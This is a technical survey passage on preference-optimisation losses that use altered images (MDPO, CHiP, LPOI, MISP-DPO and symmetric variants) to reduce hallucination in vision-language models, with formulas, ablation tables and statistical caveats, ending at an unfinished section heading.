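$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, x) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

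The difference between the two changes is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small step always widens the gap. But the step can also lower the answer's probability under the original image. If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the change is $-0.8$ under the original image and $-2.2$ under the altered one. The gap grows by 1.4 even though the answer becomes less likely under both images.

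Such a combination is plausible. *InfoPO* (2025) notes that the gradient of a response's log-probability can become very large as the response becomes improbable, and the loss makes the answer improbable under the altered image. The gradients under the two images are also likely to point in similar directions, because the answer's words are the same. In ordinary DPO, interference between examples adds to the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. In training on many pairs, each pair's gradient also affected similar responses in other pairs, and the paper suggests this as a reason preferred responses can become less likely.

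### The anchor term

Two possible outcomes of training, both with $\beta = 0.1$, show why this matters. In outcome A, the answer's log-ratio to the reference model is $+2$ under the original image and $-1$ under the altered one. The answer has therefore become 7.4 times as probable under the original image and about a third as probable under the altered one. In outcome B, the log-ratios are $-1$ and $-4$, so even under the original image the answer is only about a third as probable as it was at the start.

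| | Log-ratio, original image | Log-ratio, altered image | Image-comparison loss | Anchor term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Outcome A | +2 | −1 | 0.554 | 0.598 | 1.152 |
| Outcome B | −1 | −4 | 0.554 | 0.744 | 1.299 |

The image-comparison loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$ in both outcomes, because it depends only on the difference of 3. Ordinary DPO has the same weakness. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists many papers on its tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that the problem is worse in models that take video as input, because neighbouring frames repeat so much of the same content.

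Wang and colleagues added an anchor term that looks at the preferred response under the original image alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, x)} - \delta\right)$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the level that the implicit reward should exceed. MDPO uses $\delta = 0$. The term is then below 0.693 when the answer is more likely under the trained model than under the reference model, and above 0.693 when it is less likely. The term is 0.598 for outcome A and 0.744 for outcome B.

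The anchor penalizes making the good answer less likely but doesn't prevent it. The sum in the last column is lower for outcome B than at the start, so a model can still reduce the combined loss while making the good answer less likely. The anchor also keeps pushing the answer's probability up after the reward passes $\delta$, with decreasing strength, much like ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Because it contains only one image, a model can lower it by making the answer more probable under every image. *SLIME* (2026) uses a similar idea for text-only models, with a separate term that directly maximizes the log-probability of the preferred response.

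### MDPO

The full objective adds the three losses with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}_m} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, each of the three losses pushes the good answer up under the original image with a strength of 0.05, for a total of 0.15. One loss also pushes the rejected response down, and another pushes the good answer down under the altered image, each with a strength of 0.05. In DPO alone, the upward and downward pushes are equal at every step. The anchor adds an upward push on the good answer without a matching downward push.

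Wang and colleagues published the method at the EMNLP conference in November 2024. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 10,000 Silkie pairs for three epochs, with $\beta = 0.1$, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After comparing several kinds of alteration, they chose a random crop of the original as the altered image. They used the same data and settings for ordinary DPO. MDPO takes more computation per example because it needs the probabilities of three image-response combinations, instead of DPO's two, under both the trained and the reference model.

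| Model | Training | Object HalBench, responses (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | none | 43.0 | 8.9 | 2.11 | 58 |
| | DPO | 44.3 | 7.6 | 2.28 | 56 |
| | MDPO | 27.0 | 4.6 | 2.96 | 42 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 54.7 | 15.9 | 2.19 | 57 |
| | DPO | 49.0 | 13.0 | 2.14 | 65 |
| | MDPO | 35.7 | 9.8 | 2.39 | 54 |

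On Object HalBench, the response-level hallucination rate was 17.3 points lower with MDPO than with DPO for Bunny, and 13.3 points lower for LLaVA. If the test used the usual 300 responses, the difference is more than four standard errors for Bunny and about three for LLaVA, so both are unlikely to be due to chance. However, Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects actually present in the images on AMBER. The evidence from MMHal-Bench is weaker. Bunny's hallucination rate was 14 points lower with MDPO than with DPO, which is about two standard errors on 96 questions, and LLaVA's was only three points lower than before preference training.

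Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the objective and trained Bunny again:

| Losses used | Object HalBench, responses (%) |
|---|---|
| response comparison (DPO) | 44.3 |
| response comparison and anchor | 40.3 |
| response comparison and image comparison | 34.3 |
| all three | 27.0 |

Adding the image comparison to DPO lowers the rate by 10 points, and adding it to DPO with the anchor lowers it by 13.3. Adding the anchor lowers the rate by 4 points without the image comparison and by 7.3 with it. Each difference has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the image comparison fairly clearly has an effect, but the anchor's effect could be small. The results don't show that the two terms reinforce each other, because the extra 3.3 points could easily be noise.

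This ablation measures hallucination, not use of the image. The image-comparison loss also helps raise the probability of good answers, so some of its benefit might come from that. A better control would replace the image comparison with a larger weight on the anchor. Keeping the comparison but leaving the image unaltered wouldn't help, because the two terms would cancel and leave no gradient.

Human judges also compared answers from DPO and MDPO on MMHal-Bench. They found MDPO's answer as good or better on 89 percent of the questions, and DPO's as good or better on 68 percent. MDPO therefore won on about 32 percent of the questions, lost on 11 percent, and tied on the rest. This is useful support for MDPO, given the doubts about GPT-4 as a grader on this benchmark.

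MDPO improved a great deal on questions with a false premise, such as "What is the fork made of?" for the photograph without a fork. The text of these questions suggests a wrong answer that only the image can contradict, so they are a likely place for a benefit to appear. But the benchmark has only twelve of them, so moving two answers from the lowest grade to the highest raises the average for this type by a full point.

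### CHiP

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, combined the image-comparison loss with finer comparisons of the two responses. A preference between whole descriptions doesn't tell the model which words made one of them worse. If the only error is "next to a fork", the loss for the whole response spreads its push over many harmless words as well. CHiP therefore compares responses at three levels:

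- The response-level term is the usual response-comparison loss.
- The segment-level term gives extra weight to the passages where the two responses differ.
- The token-level term concerns how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the reference model along each response.

For the segment-level term, let $y_c$ be the tokens in the changed passages and $p_i$ the probability of token $y_i$ given the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens. The log-probability in the DPO formula then becomes a weighted average:

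$$\log \pi^{\text{seg}}(y \mid m, x) = \frac{1}{|y| + \gamma |y_c|}\left(\sum_{y_i \in y} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p_i\right)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a token in "next to a fork" would count twice as much as a token in "a dining table". Dividing by the total weight keeps a response from gaining an advantage by being long.

The token-level term measures drift by summing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models at each position. It subtracts the drift along the rejected response from the drift along the preferred one. The training program treats the drift along the preferred response as a constant, so only the drift along the rejected response has a gradient. In Fu and colleagues' version of the term, lowering it lets the model move further from the reference along the rejected response.

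The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CHiP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}_m} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}} + 0.1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

Unlike MDPO, it has no anchor. Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with $\lambda = 3$ and Muffin-13B with $\lambda = 1$, both with $\beta = 0.5$, on about 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V. People had corrected the hallucinations in these responses, so the changed passages are mostly the errors. The altered image was the original with added noise.

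The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 14.1 percent for LLaVA-1.6 without further training, 11.0 with DPO and 4.9 with CHiP. For Muffin, the rates were 21.5, 13.1 and 6.2. On AMBER, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 38.9 percent with DPO to 24.5 with CHiP for LLaVA-1.6, and from 26.5 to 17.6 for Muffin. Results on HallusionBench were mixed for LLaVA-1.6, which answered more of the questions correctly with CHiP than with DPO (58.5 against 56.6 percent) but answered every question correctly for fewer of the images (26.0 against 28.3 percent).

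CHiP differs from DPO in three terms, so the contribution of the image comparison has to come from the ablation, which used LLaVA-1.6:

| Losses used | Object HalBench, responses (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| response (DPO) | 11.0 | 6.6 |
| response, image | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| response, segment, token | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| response, image, token | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| response, image, segment | 6.1 | 3.8 |
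| all four | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Adding the image comparison to DPO alone lowers the rate by 1.3 points, or about four responses in 300, which is well within the noise. Adding it to the segment and token terms lowers the rate by 4.3 points, or about thirteen responses, which is about two standard errors. The image comparison may work better when the response comparison already identifies which words are wrong, but confirming this would take more runs. The effect of adding it to DPO is much smaller than in MDPO's ablation, where it was 10 points. Bunny started from a rate of over 40 percent and LLaVA-1.6 from a much lower one, and the preference data and altered images also differed.

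Human judges preferred CHiP to DPO less clearly than they preferred MDPO to DPO. They rated CHiP and DPO equal on 63.5 percent of the MMHal-Bench questions, CHiP better on 24 percent (23 questions), and DPO better on 12.5 percent (12 questions). Chance could produce a split of 23 to 12.

Fu and colleagues also examined the internal representations of 150 COCO images and their descriptions. After DPO alone, the images and the accurate descriptions remained far apart. Adding the image comparison brought them closer, which fits its purpose, although the evidence is a plot of three principal components rather than a measurement. The vision encoder stayed frozen in the main experiments, so training could only change how the model uses the encoder's features. Training the encoder as well didn't help CHiP, whose response-level rate was then 5.3 percent instead of 4.9.

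### Ablations in other models

Feng and colleagues removed the response comparison as well as the image comparison, which neither MDPO's nor CHiP's ablation did. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on preference data with 13,000 images, using the version of the loss without a reference model. In the altered images, important regions were masked.

| Losses used | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) | AMBER CHAIR (%) |
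|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 2.11 | 54 | 7.8 |
| image | 2.44 | 45 | 4.2 |
| response | 2.81 | 38 | 2.5 |
| both | 3.02 | 36 | 1.9 |

The image comparison reduces hallucination even without rejected responses, but the response comparison alone does considerably better. Adding the image comparison to the response comparison gains another 0.6 points on AMBER, while the two-point change on MMHal-Bench is too small to interpret. Feng and colleagues set the image comparison's weight in the combined loss to 0.2 because that value gave the best results.

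*Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) also applies the three-part objective to sound, training Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about recordings. The second recording in each comparison was silent. Accuracy on the validation questions was 56.0 percent before training and 71.4 percent with all three losses. It was 70.4 percent without the response comparison, 68.9 without the comparison of recordings, and 64.0 without the anchor.

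Here the anchor mattered most, whereas for Bunny the image comparison did. The answer format probably explains much of this difference. In the audio task the model answers with a single letter, so the anchor in effect trains it directly on the correct letter, which should raise accuracy whatever the other losses do. Cosgrove and colleagues report no run with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so their result doesn't separate the benefit of the comparison from the benefit of learning the task.

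## Which altered images give a useful training signal

The image-comparison loss doesn't account for whether the answer is false for the altered image, so the first training step pushes down the answer's probability under that image equally strongly either way. If the alteration crops out only an empty corner of the dining table, the model learns to give a correct description a lower probability. The choice of alteration therefore determines whether the model learns anything useful.

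### Two conditions

A valid altered image meets two conditions:

1. The fixed answer is false for it, or at least has less support in it than in the original.
2. It differs from the original in little else.

For the answer "The cup is white", a copy of the photograph with the cup repainted red meets both conditions. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou et al., 2026) formalizes the same idea by writing an image as $m = f(c, C, U)$, where $c$ is the detail that the answer depends on, $C$ is the rest of the scene, and $U$ covers things like style and lighting. The ideal alteration changes only $c$.

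The gradient shows why the second condition matters. A training step moves the model along $g_w - g_l$, the difference between the answer's gradients under the two images. Take the answer "A white cup stands next to a bowl of broccoli". The photograph with the red cup supports "bowl" and "broccoli" as well as the original does, so the two gradients for these words nearly cancel, and most of what remains comes from "white". If the altered image is a photograph of a beach, every content word contributes, and the two images also differ in colour, layout and sharpness. The model may then lower the loss through a shortcut, using a feature such as sharpness to recognise the altered image without checking the answer against it.

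| Altered image | Is the answer false or less supported? | Is little else different? |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | only if it loses something the answer mentions | mostly, though framing and scale change |
| Rotation | usually not | no, everything changes orientation |
| Noise | less supported if the noise is strong | no, the texture changes everywhere |
| Black image | unsupported | no |
| Unrelated photograph | almost always false | no |
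| Retrieved lookalike | often false in some details | partly: same topic, different scene |
| Synthetic image | depends on the caption used to make it | no, style and background change |
| Local edit | yes, if the edit succeeds | yes, apart from editing artefacts |

### Crops, rotation and other simple alterations

Rotation is hard to justify. The photograph of the table still shows a bowl of broccoli and a cup when it is turned by 90 degrees, so the description is still true. Many statements about position also remain true, since most people would say that the bowl stands on the table even in an upside-down photograph. Training on such pairs lowers the probability of correct answers for rotated photographs, which could make the model worse at recognizing objects in unusual orientations. Mirroring is more useful because it makes "The cup is to the left of the bowl" false and changes little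 else, but it only works for answers that mention left or right.

Liu and colleagues named rotation as an example of an alteration but did not include it in their comparison of image types. Wang and colleagues did not test it separately either, so neither comparison estimates its effect.

Cropping out the right-hand tenth of the photograph might leave every object in place. Such a crop probably does limited harm, because the two images are so similar that their gradients nearly cancel. Another crop might cut off the bowl, which gives a larger gradient, mostly from "bowl" and "broccoli". Random crops could therefore work fairly well even if many of them leave the answer true.

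Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of altered image in MDPO, using Bunny-v1.0-3B and the 10,000 Silkie pairs. The first row below, from their ablation, has no image comparison.

| Altered image | Object HalBench, responses (%) |
|---|---|
| none (response comparison and anchor only) | 40.3 |
| random image | 40.7 |
| crop, 20–50% | 33.7 |
| MoCo v2 augmentation | 32.3 |
| crop, 0–20% | 27.0 |

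MoCo v2, a method for training image encoders, augments images with a combination of crops, colour changes, blur and mirroring. Using a random image as the altered image was no better than using no image comparison. A random image satisfies the first condition almost perfectly but fails the second completely. This is probably because the model can widen the gap by making answers less likely for photographs on an entirely different topic, which doesn't help it decide whether there is a fork on a particular table. It is less likely that such pairs are too easy to learn from, since the loss starts at the same value for easy and hard pairs.

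If the test used the usual 300 responses, the random image and the best crop differ by more than three standard errors. The crops and the MoCo v2 augmentation differ from one another by less than two standard errors, so their order is uncertain.

It is also unclear what the percentages mean. Wang and colleagues write of "cropping less than 20%" and elsewhere of parts that are "erased", which doesn't settle whether the percentage is the part removed or the part kept. The two readings have opposite implications:

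- If it is the part removed, the best crops kept at least four fifths of the picture. Most answers would stay largely true, and the gentlest alteration worked best.
- If it is the part kept, the best crops showed at most a fifth of the picture. Most answers would lose much of their support, and the harsher crop worked best.

Noise and black images remove evidence without contradicting the answer. Training the model to make an answer less likely when the image is black does act on the language prior. But the black image is the same in every pair, so the model can learn to make all detailed answers unlikely whenever it appears. It gets no practice in telling two similar photographs apart. The silent recordings that Cosgrove and colleagues used with their audio model have the same limitation, although removing the comparison with silence lowered accuracy slightly.

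### Lookalikes and synthetic images

Liu and colleagues tested five types of altered image on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

- a completely black image
- a random crop with half the original width and height
- the original with strong Gaussian noise
- a synthetic image, which the image generator FLUX.1-dev drew from LLaVA's own caption of the original
- the most similar other image in the dataset, according to CLIP

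Liu and colleagues trained the model on each type of altered image with both MDPO and SymMPO, their own loss, which also uses a correct answer for the altered image. On Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench and AMBER, the lookalikes, noisy images and synthetic images worked better than the black images and crops. SymMPO did better than MDPO with every type except black images. They suggest that black images are the exception because there is no meaningful correct answer about a black image for SymMPO to use.

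They explain the ranking by how similar the altered images are to the original. Lookalikes, noisy images and synthetic images keep more of the original's content, whereas a crop can lose whatever the prompt asks about. Their explanation is about SymMPO's symmetric comparison, so the ranking may not apply equally to the image-comparison loss. For that loss, removing what the prompt asks about from the image is a reasonable way to make the answer false.

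The poor result for crops doesn't necessarily conflict with the good result in MDPO. A crop with half the width and height keeps a quarter of the area. If Wang and colleagues' percentages refer to the area kept, this crop falls within their less successful range, and if they refer to the area removed, it removes more than any crop they tried. The good result for noise is more informative because noise doesn't contradict the answer, so weakening the evidence for an answer may be enough to give a useful training signal.

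Lookalikes and synthetic images can easily fail the first condition. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the original shows two men and a woman sharing a meal, and the lookalike shows two men, a woman and a child. "Two men and a woman are sharing a meal" is still true of the second photograph, though incomplete. Synthetic images have a similar problem because the generator draws what the caption mentions. If LLaVA's caption for the table invents a fork, the synthetic image will probably include the fork along with the bowl of broccoli and the cup, so the good description remains true. SymMPO avoids part of this problem by using an answer written for the new image.

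### Building small differences

Wu and colleagues tried to meet both conditions with MVC, the set of about 11,000 pairs on which they also ran ordinary DPO. They started from CounterCurate and a second collection, FineCops-Ref, where the two images in a pair differ in an object, an attribute, a count or the position of objects. Image generators and editors produced the altered images for all but the position pairs. Synthetic images often fail to contradict the original, so Wu and colleagues kept only pairs that pass two filters:

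- **CLIP similarity above 0.7.** They used SigLIP, a CLIP-style encoder trained on images with captions, whose vectors mostly reflect the overall content. This filter removes pairs on different topics.
- **DINOv2 similarity below 0.5.** DINOv2 learned from images alone and is more sensitive to visual detail. This filter removes pairs in which the alteration changed too little.

GPT-4o then wrote a question that suits both images and turned the short captions into conversational answers.

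The second filter conflicts with the second condition. If an editor repaints one small cup, the DINOv2 similarity will probably stay far above 0.5, and the filter will discard the pair. MVC's pairs are therefore close in content but can look quite different. This may be useful, because a model with a frozen vision encoder can only learn from differences that appear in the encoder's output.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of this data preparation by training LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B with their symmetric loss on 11,149 raw pairs. The model improved on the untrained version by an average of 6.8 percent across nine benchmark metrics, compared with 8.6 percent when trained on MVC. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 35 percent in both cases. The raw pairs were unfiltered and their text had not been rewritten, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering alone contributed.

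MVC did not consistently help MDPO. When Wu and colleagues replaced VLFeedback with MVC, MDPO's average improvement rose from 1.9 to 4.7 percent for LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B but fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Ordinary DPO, whose loss doesn't use an altered image, improved both models at least as much as MDPO did on the same data. Much of MVC's value may therefore come from its pairs of answers.

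### Editing one detail

Deng and colleagues edited the original photographs instead of generating new ones. They began with about 21,400 samples from Liu and colleagues' dataset, each with a good and a rejected answer, and processed them in four steps:

1. The multimodal model QwenVL-Plus looks for an error in the rejected answer that contradicts the good one, and writes an instruction that would make the error true. If the good answer is "The cup is white" and the rejected one is "The cup is red", the instruction is to make the cup red. If there is no suitable error, the instruction contradicts some detail of the good answer instead.
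2. QwenVL-Plus rewrites the good answer for the new image, changing as few words as possible. Here, it replaces "white" with "red".
3. Qwen-Image-Edit, an image editor, carries out the instruction. The program pads the photograph to a square beforehand and removes the padding afterwards, so the unedited areas stay aligned with the original.
4. QwenVL-Plus checks the result. It corrects small mismatches in the text and discards failed edits and images with unintended changes.

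The first step requires the error to contradict the good answer, which matters when the edit adds an object. The rejected description of the table mentions a fork, and an editor could add one to the image. The good answer, "A bowl of broccoli and a cup stand on a dining table", would still be true. Adding a fork makes an answer false only if the answer rules out a fork, for example "There is no cutlery on the table".

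The pipeline produced 19,453 usable samples, 91 percent of the original set. Of these, 10,632 changed an attribute, 7,993 changed whether something exists, and only 828 changed a relation. The edited images had an average CLIP similarity of 94.72 out of 100 to their originals, compared with 72.88 for Liu and colleagues' synthetic images. Editing took 14 seconds per image on one H20 GPU, or roughly 80 GPU-hours for the whole set.

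Deng and colleagues then trained two models with six methods, on synthetic and on edited data. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks, including HallusionBench and AMBER's questions. V-DPO is another preference method that uses altered images, and S-VCO is Wu and colleagues' symmetric loss. IC-VCO is Deng and colleagues' method, which shows the model both images at once.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B: synthetic | Edited | LLaVA-OneVision-7B: synthetic | Edited |
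|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| MDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

All twelve comparisons favour the edited data, by 0.08 to 1.23 points. Any one of these gains could be noise, but their consistent direction suggests the edited data is somewhat better. The edited pairs were also harder, since during training IC-VCO preferred the correct answer less often on them than on the synthetic pairs.

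The images account for only part of the gains, because the edited data also has more closely matched answers and every method used masks that mark the words affected by the edit. When Deng and colleagues removed the mask from IC-VCO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, the score fell from 63.35 to 63.10, so the mask accounts for about half of IC-VCO's 0.52-point gain. Ordinary DPO also improved, although its loss never compares two images. Deng and colleagues split each sample into two for DPO, so it also trained on the edited images as ordinary inputs.

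The averages combine larger gains and losses on individual tests. On AMBER's existence questions, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B scored 2.3 to 6.4 points higher with edited data than with synthetic data. These gains may reflect less object hallucination, but a stronger tendency to answer "no" would also raise the scores. On CRPE, a separate test of object recognition, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.7. Scores on AMBER's relation questions fell for all six methods, with the largest drop, 5.1 points, for IC-VCO. Deng and colleagues suggest that the small number of relation edits may explain these weak results. They did not measure hallucination in free descriptions.

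### Hiding an object step by step

An altered image can match an answer to a degree. In *LPOI*, Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) made series of images in which an object gradually disappears. An object detector finds an object that the good answer mentions, such as a bowl, and a program covers more and more of the box around it. With five images, it covers 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the box. A red circle draws attention to the covered area.

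The method tests the first condition directly by using the multimodal model Idefics2-8B to check whether the answer still seems correct when the mask covers the whole box. If it does, perhaps because the surroundings reveal what the object is, the program tries another object.

Let $S_k$ be the answer's implicit reward under image $k$, with the images ordered from fully visible to fully covered. The loss for a list of $L$ images is

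$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{L} e^{S_j}}$$

The first fraction is the probability that the full image ranks above all the others. The second is the probability that the next image ranks above those after it, and so on. With two images, this is the image-comparison loss.

At the start of training, all rewards are zero, and the loss pushes the answer's log-probability in these directions:

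| Part of the box covered | Five images | Two images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | up, $0.80\beta$ | up, $0.50\beta$ |
| 25% | up, $0.55\beta$ | |
| 50% | up, $0.22\beta$ | |
| 75% | down, $0.28\beta$ | |
| 100% | down, $1.28\beta$ | down, $0.50\beta$ |

The answer therefore becomes more likely even when half the box is covered, which is sensible if the bowl is still recognizable. Training pushes hardest on the fully covered image, where it lowers the answer's likelihood more than twice as strongly as in a two-image comparison. All the altered images have a mask, so the model can't rank them just by detecting one, but it could still rank them by the size of the mask.

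Pesaran zadeh and colleagues added this loss to the response comparison and the anchor, and trained three models on 10,000 Silkie pairs:

| Model | Training | Object HalBench, responses (%) | AMBER Hal (%) | AMBER Cover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 49.7 | 31.9 | 49.8 |
| | DPO | 42.3 | 33.7 | 53.2 |
| | MDPO | 30.7 | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| | LPOI | 24.3 | 26.4 | 51.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 44.3 | 30.2 | 51.0 |
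| | DPO | 38.3 | 31.8 | 54.3 |
| | MDPO | 33.3 | 25.0 | 52.6 |
| | LPOI | 24.3 | 22.3 | 52.9 |
| Idefics2-8B | none | 6.3 | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| | DPO | 6.0 | 8.1 | 37.4 |
| | MDPO | 7.3 | 6.2 | 37.7 |
| | LPOI | 5.3 | 5.7 | 36.4 |

LPOI has the lowest hallucination rates for every model. On Object HalBench, its advantage over MDPO is a little under two standard errors for the 7B LLaVA and more than two for the 13B, again assuming 300 responses. The two methods have about the same Cover on both LLaVA models, so LPOI's lower rates there do not come from naming fewer real objects. For Idefics2-8B, which already hallucinates very little, the two-point difference is about six responses.

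LPOI differs from MDPO in two ways. It hides a particular object instead of cropping at random, and it ranks several images instead of two. Either difference could explain the gain, because Pesaran zadeh and colleagues did not train a version with the same masks and only two images. When they varied the length of the list for Idefics2-8B, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 7.3 percent with three images, 6.7 with four and 5.3 with five, but the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 36 percent. This is weak evidence for longer lists, and the stronger downward push might account for some of the effect.

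Longer lists also take more computation. One pass through 5,000 examples took 6.2 hours with five images, compared with 4.0 hours for MDPO. When Pesaran zadeh and colleagues gave each method 20 GPU-hours, LPOI still had a lower response-level rate than MDPO, at 5.3 percent compared with 8.7 percent. The check with Idefics2-8B added more than five hours of preparation for 10,000 examples. Without the check, the rate was 6.0 percent instead of 5.3 percent, a difference of about two responses.

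### Several different photographs at once

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the original with three other photographs at once. Their method, MISP-DPO, doesn't rank the three among themselves. If $a_i$ is the answer's implicit reward under altered image $i$ minus its reward under the original, the loss for $N$ altered images is

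$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a_i}\Big)$$

With one altered image, this is the same as the image-comparison loss. With three altered images, the largest share of the downward push goes to the image that gives the answer the highest reward. For example, if the values of $a_i$ are 1, 0 and 0, the first image gets 58 percent of the push.

The three photographs come from COCO. MISP-DPO uses CLIP to represent how each candidate differs from the original, then uses a sparse autoencoder to break that difference down into a small number of features. It favours candidates that differ from the original in large or unusual ways and also differ from one another. For a photograph of a fruit cake, it chose images of other cakes and of sandwiches. Such images usually meet the first condition, but they differ from the original in many ways. The variety is meant to stop the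 model from relying on any single difference.

Li and colleagues trained three models on about 5,000 RLHF-V samples. They also tried three random COCO photographs in place of the selected ones. These are the hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench, in percent:

| Model | Untrained | DPO | Three random photographs | Three selected photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
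| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.3 | 18.8 | 16.7 | 13.5 |

Adding random photographs to DPO did not consistently help, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for random images. Selected photographs did better than random ones in all three models, but only by three to five questions out of 96, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B they were no better than DPO alone. MISP-DPO also did better than MDPO, at 32.3 against 49.8 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where lower is better. However, Li and colleagues trained MDPO with a different $\beta$, so the difference may not come from the choice of images alone.

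They also tried the three photographs most similar to the original. The rate was then 12.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one question more than with the selected photographs, and 19.8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, six questions more. The answer may more often still be true of photographs this similar. Results were best with three photographs, and accuracy on HallusionBench fell with five.

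## Shortcuts and the symmetric form of the loss

A crop, a noisy copy or a synthetic picture usually has some feature that the original photograph lacks. A model that detects this feature can lower the image-comparison loss without checking the answer against the image.

### How damage alone can lower the loss

Suppose a model trained on blurred copies learns only to make detailed answers less likely and vague ones more likely when a photograph looks blurred. If this lowers the log-probability of every detailed answer by 10 and $\beta = 0.1$, the image-comparison loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313 for "A dog is sitting on the sofa" and for any other detailed description. The model has lowered its loss without learning anything that would help it describe a sharp photograph.

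Wu and colleagues raise this objection to crops and noise. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, likewise write that such images teach models trivial cues of "damage". Deng and colleagues extend the argument to synthetic and retrieved images. They cite simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on whichever feature separates the training examples most easily. One such feature could be a picture's overall style, which is easier to detect than the colour of one cup.

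A direct test would give the trained model new images of two kinds. Some would have the same damage as in training but leave the answer true, and others would be undamaged but contradict the answer. A model that relies on the shortcut would lower the answer's probability a lot for the damaged images but hardly at all for the contradicting ones.

None of these three papers reports such a test. Their evidence for the shortcut is mainly benchmark scores. Deng and colleagues' synthetic pairs were easier to learn than their edited ones, which fits the argument. But synthetic images also differ from the originals in more of their content, so even a model that checks the answer should be able to tell them apart more easily.

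### Each image serves once as the original

The symmetric remedy gives the altered image a true answer of its own. Take a photograph of a dog on a sofa and an edited copy with a cat in its place. The prompt is "What is on the sofa?", and the answers are "A dog is sitting on the sofa" and "A cat is sitting on the sofa". Write $\hat r(m, y)$ for the implicit reward of answer $y$ under image $m$, leaving out the prompt. The simplest symmetric loss is

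$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_{\text{dog}}, y_{\text{dog}}) - \hat r(m_{\text{cat}}, y_{\text{dog}})\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_{\text{cat}}, y_{\text{cat}}) - \hat r(m_{\text{dog}}, y_{\text{cat}})\big)$$

Suppose the editor gives the cat picture an unnaturally smooth look, and the model lowers the log-probability of both answers by 10 whenever it detects that look. The term for the dog answer falls to 0.313. The term for the cat answer rises to 1.313, because that answer is now less likely under the picture it describes. The total rises from 1.386 to 1.627, whereas the same rule lowered the one-sided loss.

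Symmetry also trains the model on the words of the second answer, which the one-sided loss leaves out. Here, "cat" belongs to an answer that must become less likely under the dog picture. The two differences in the loss add up to the same total as the two preferences for the right answer, one under each image:

$$\big[\hat r(m_{\text{dog}}, y_{\text{dog}}) - \hat r(m_{\text{dog}}, y_{\text{cat}})\big] + \big[\hat r(m_{\text{cat}}, y_{\text{cat}}) - \hat r(m_{\text{cat}}, y_{\text{dog}})\big]$$

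The remedy blocks cues that lie in the image alone, but the model can still combine a cue in the image with one in the text. Suppose the edited pictures look synthetic and their answers tend to describe unusual things, such as a pink bus. The model could then lower both terms of the loss by making unusual answers more likely under synthetic-looking pictures and ordinary answers more likely under natural ones.

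### S-VCO

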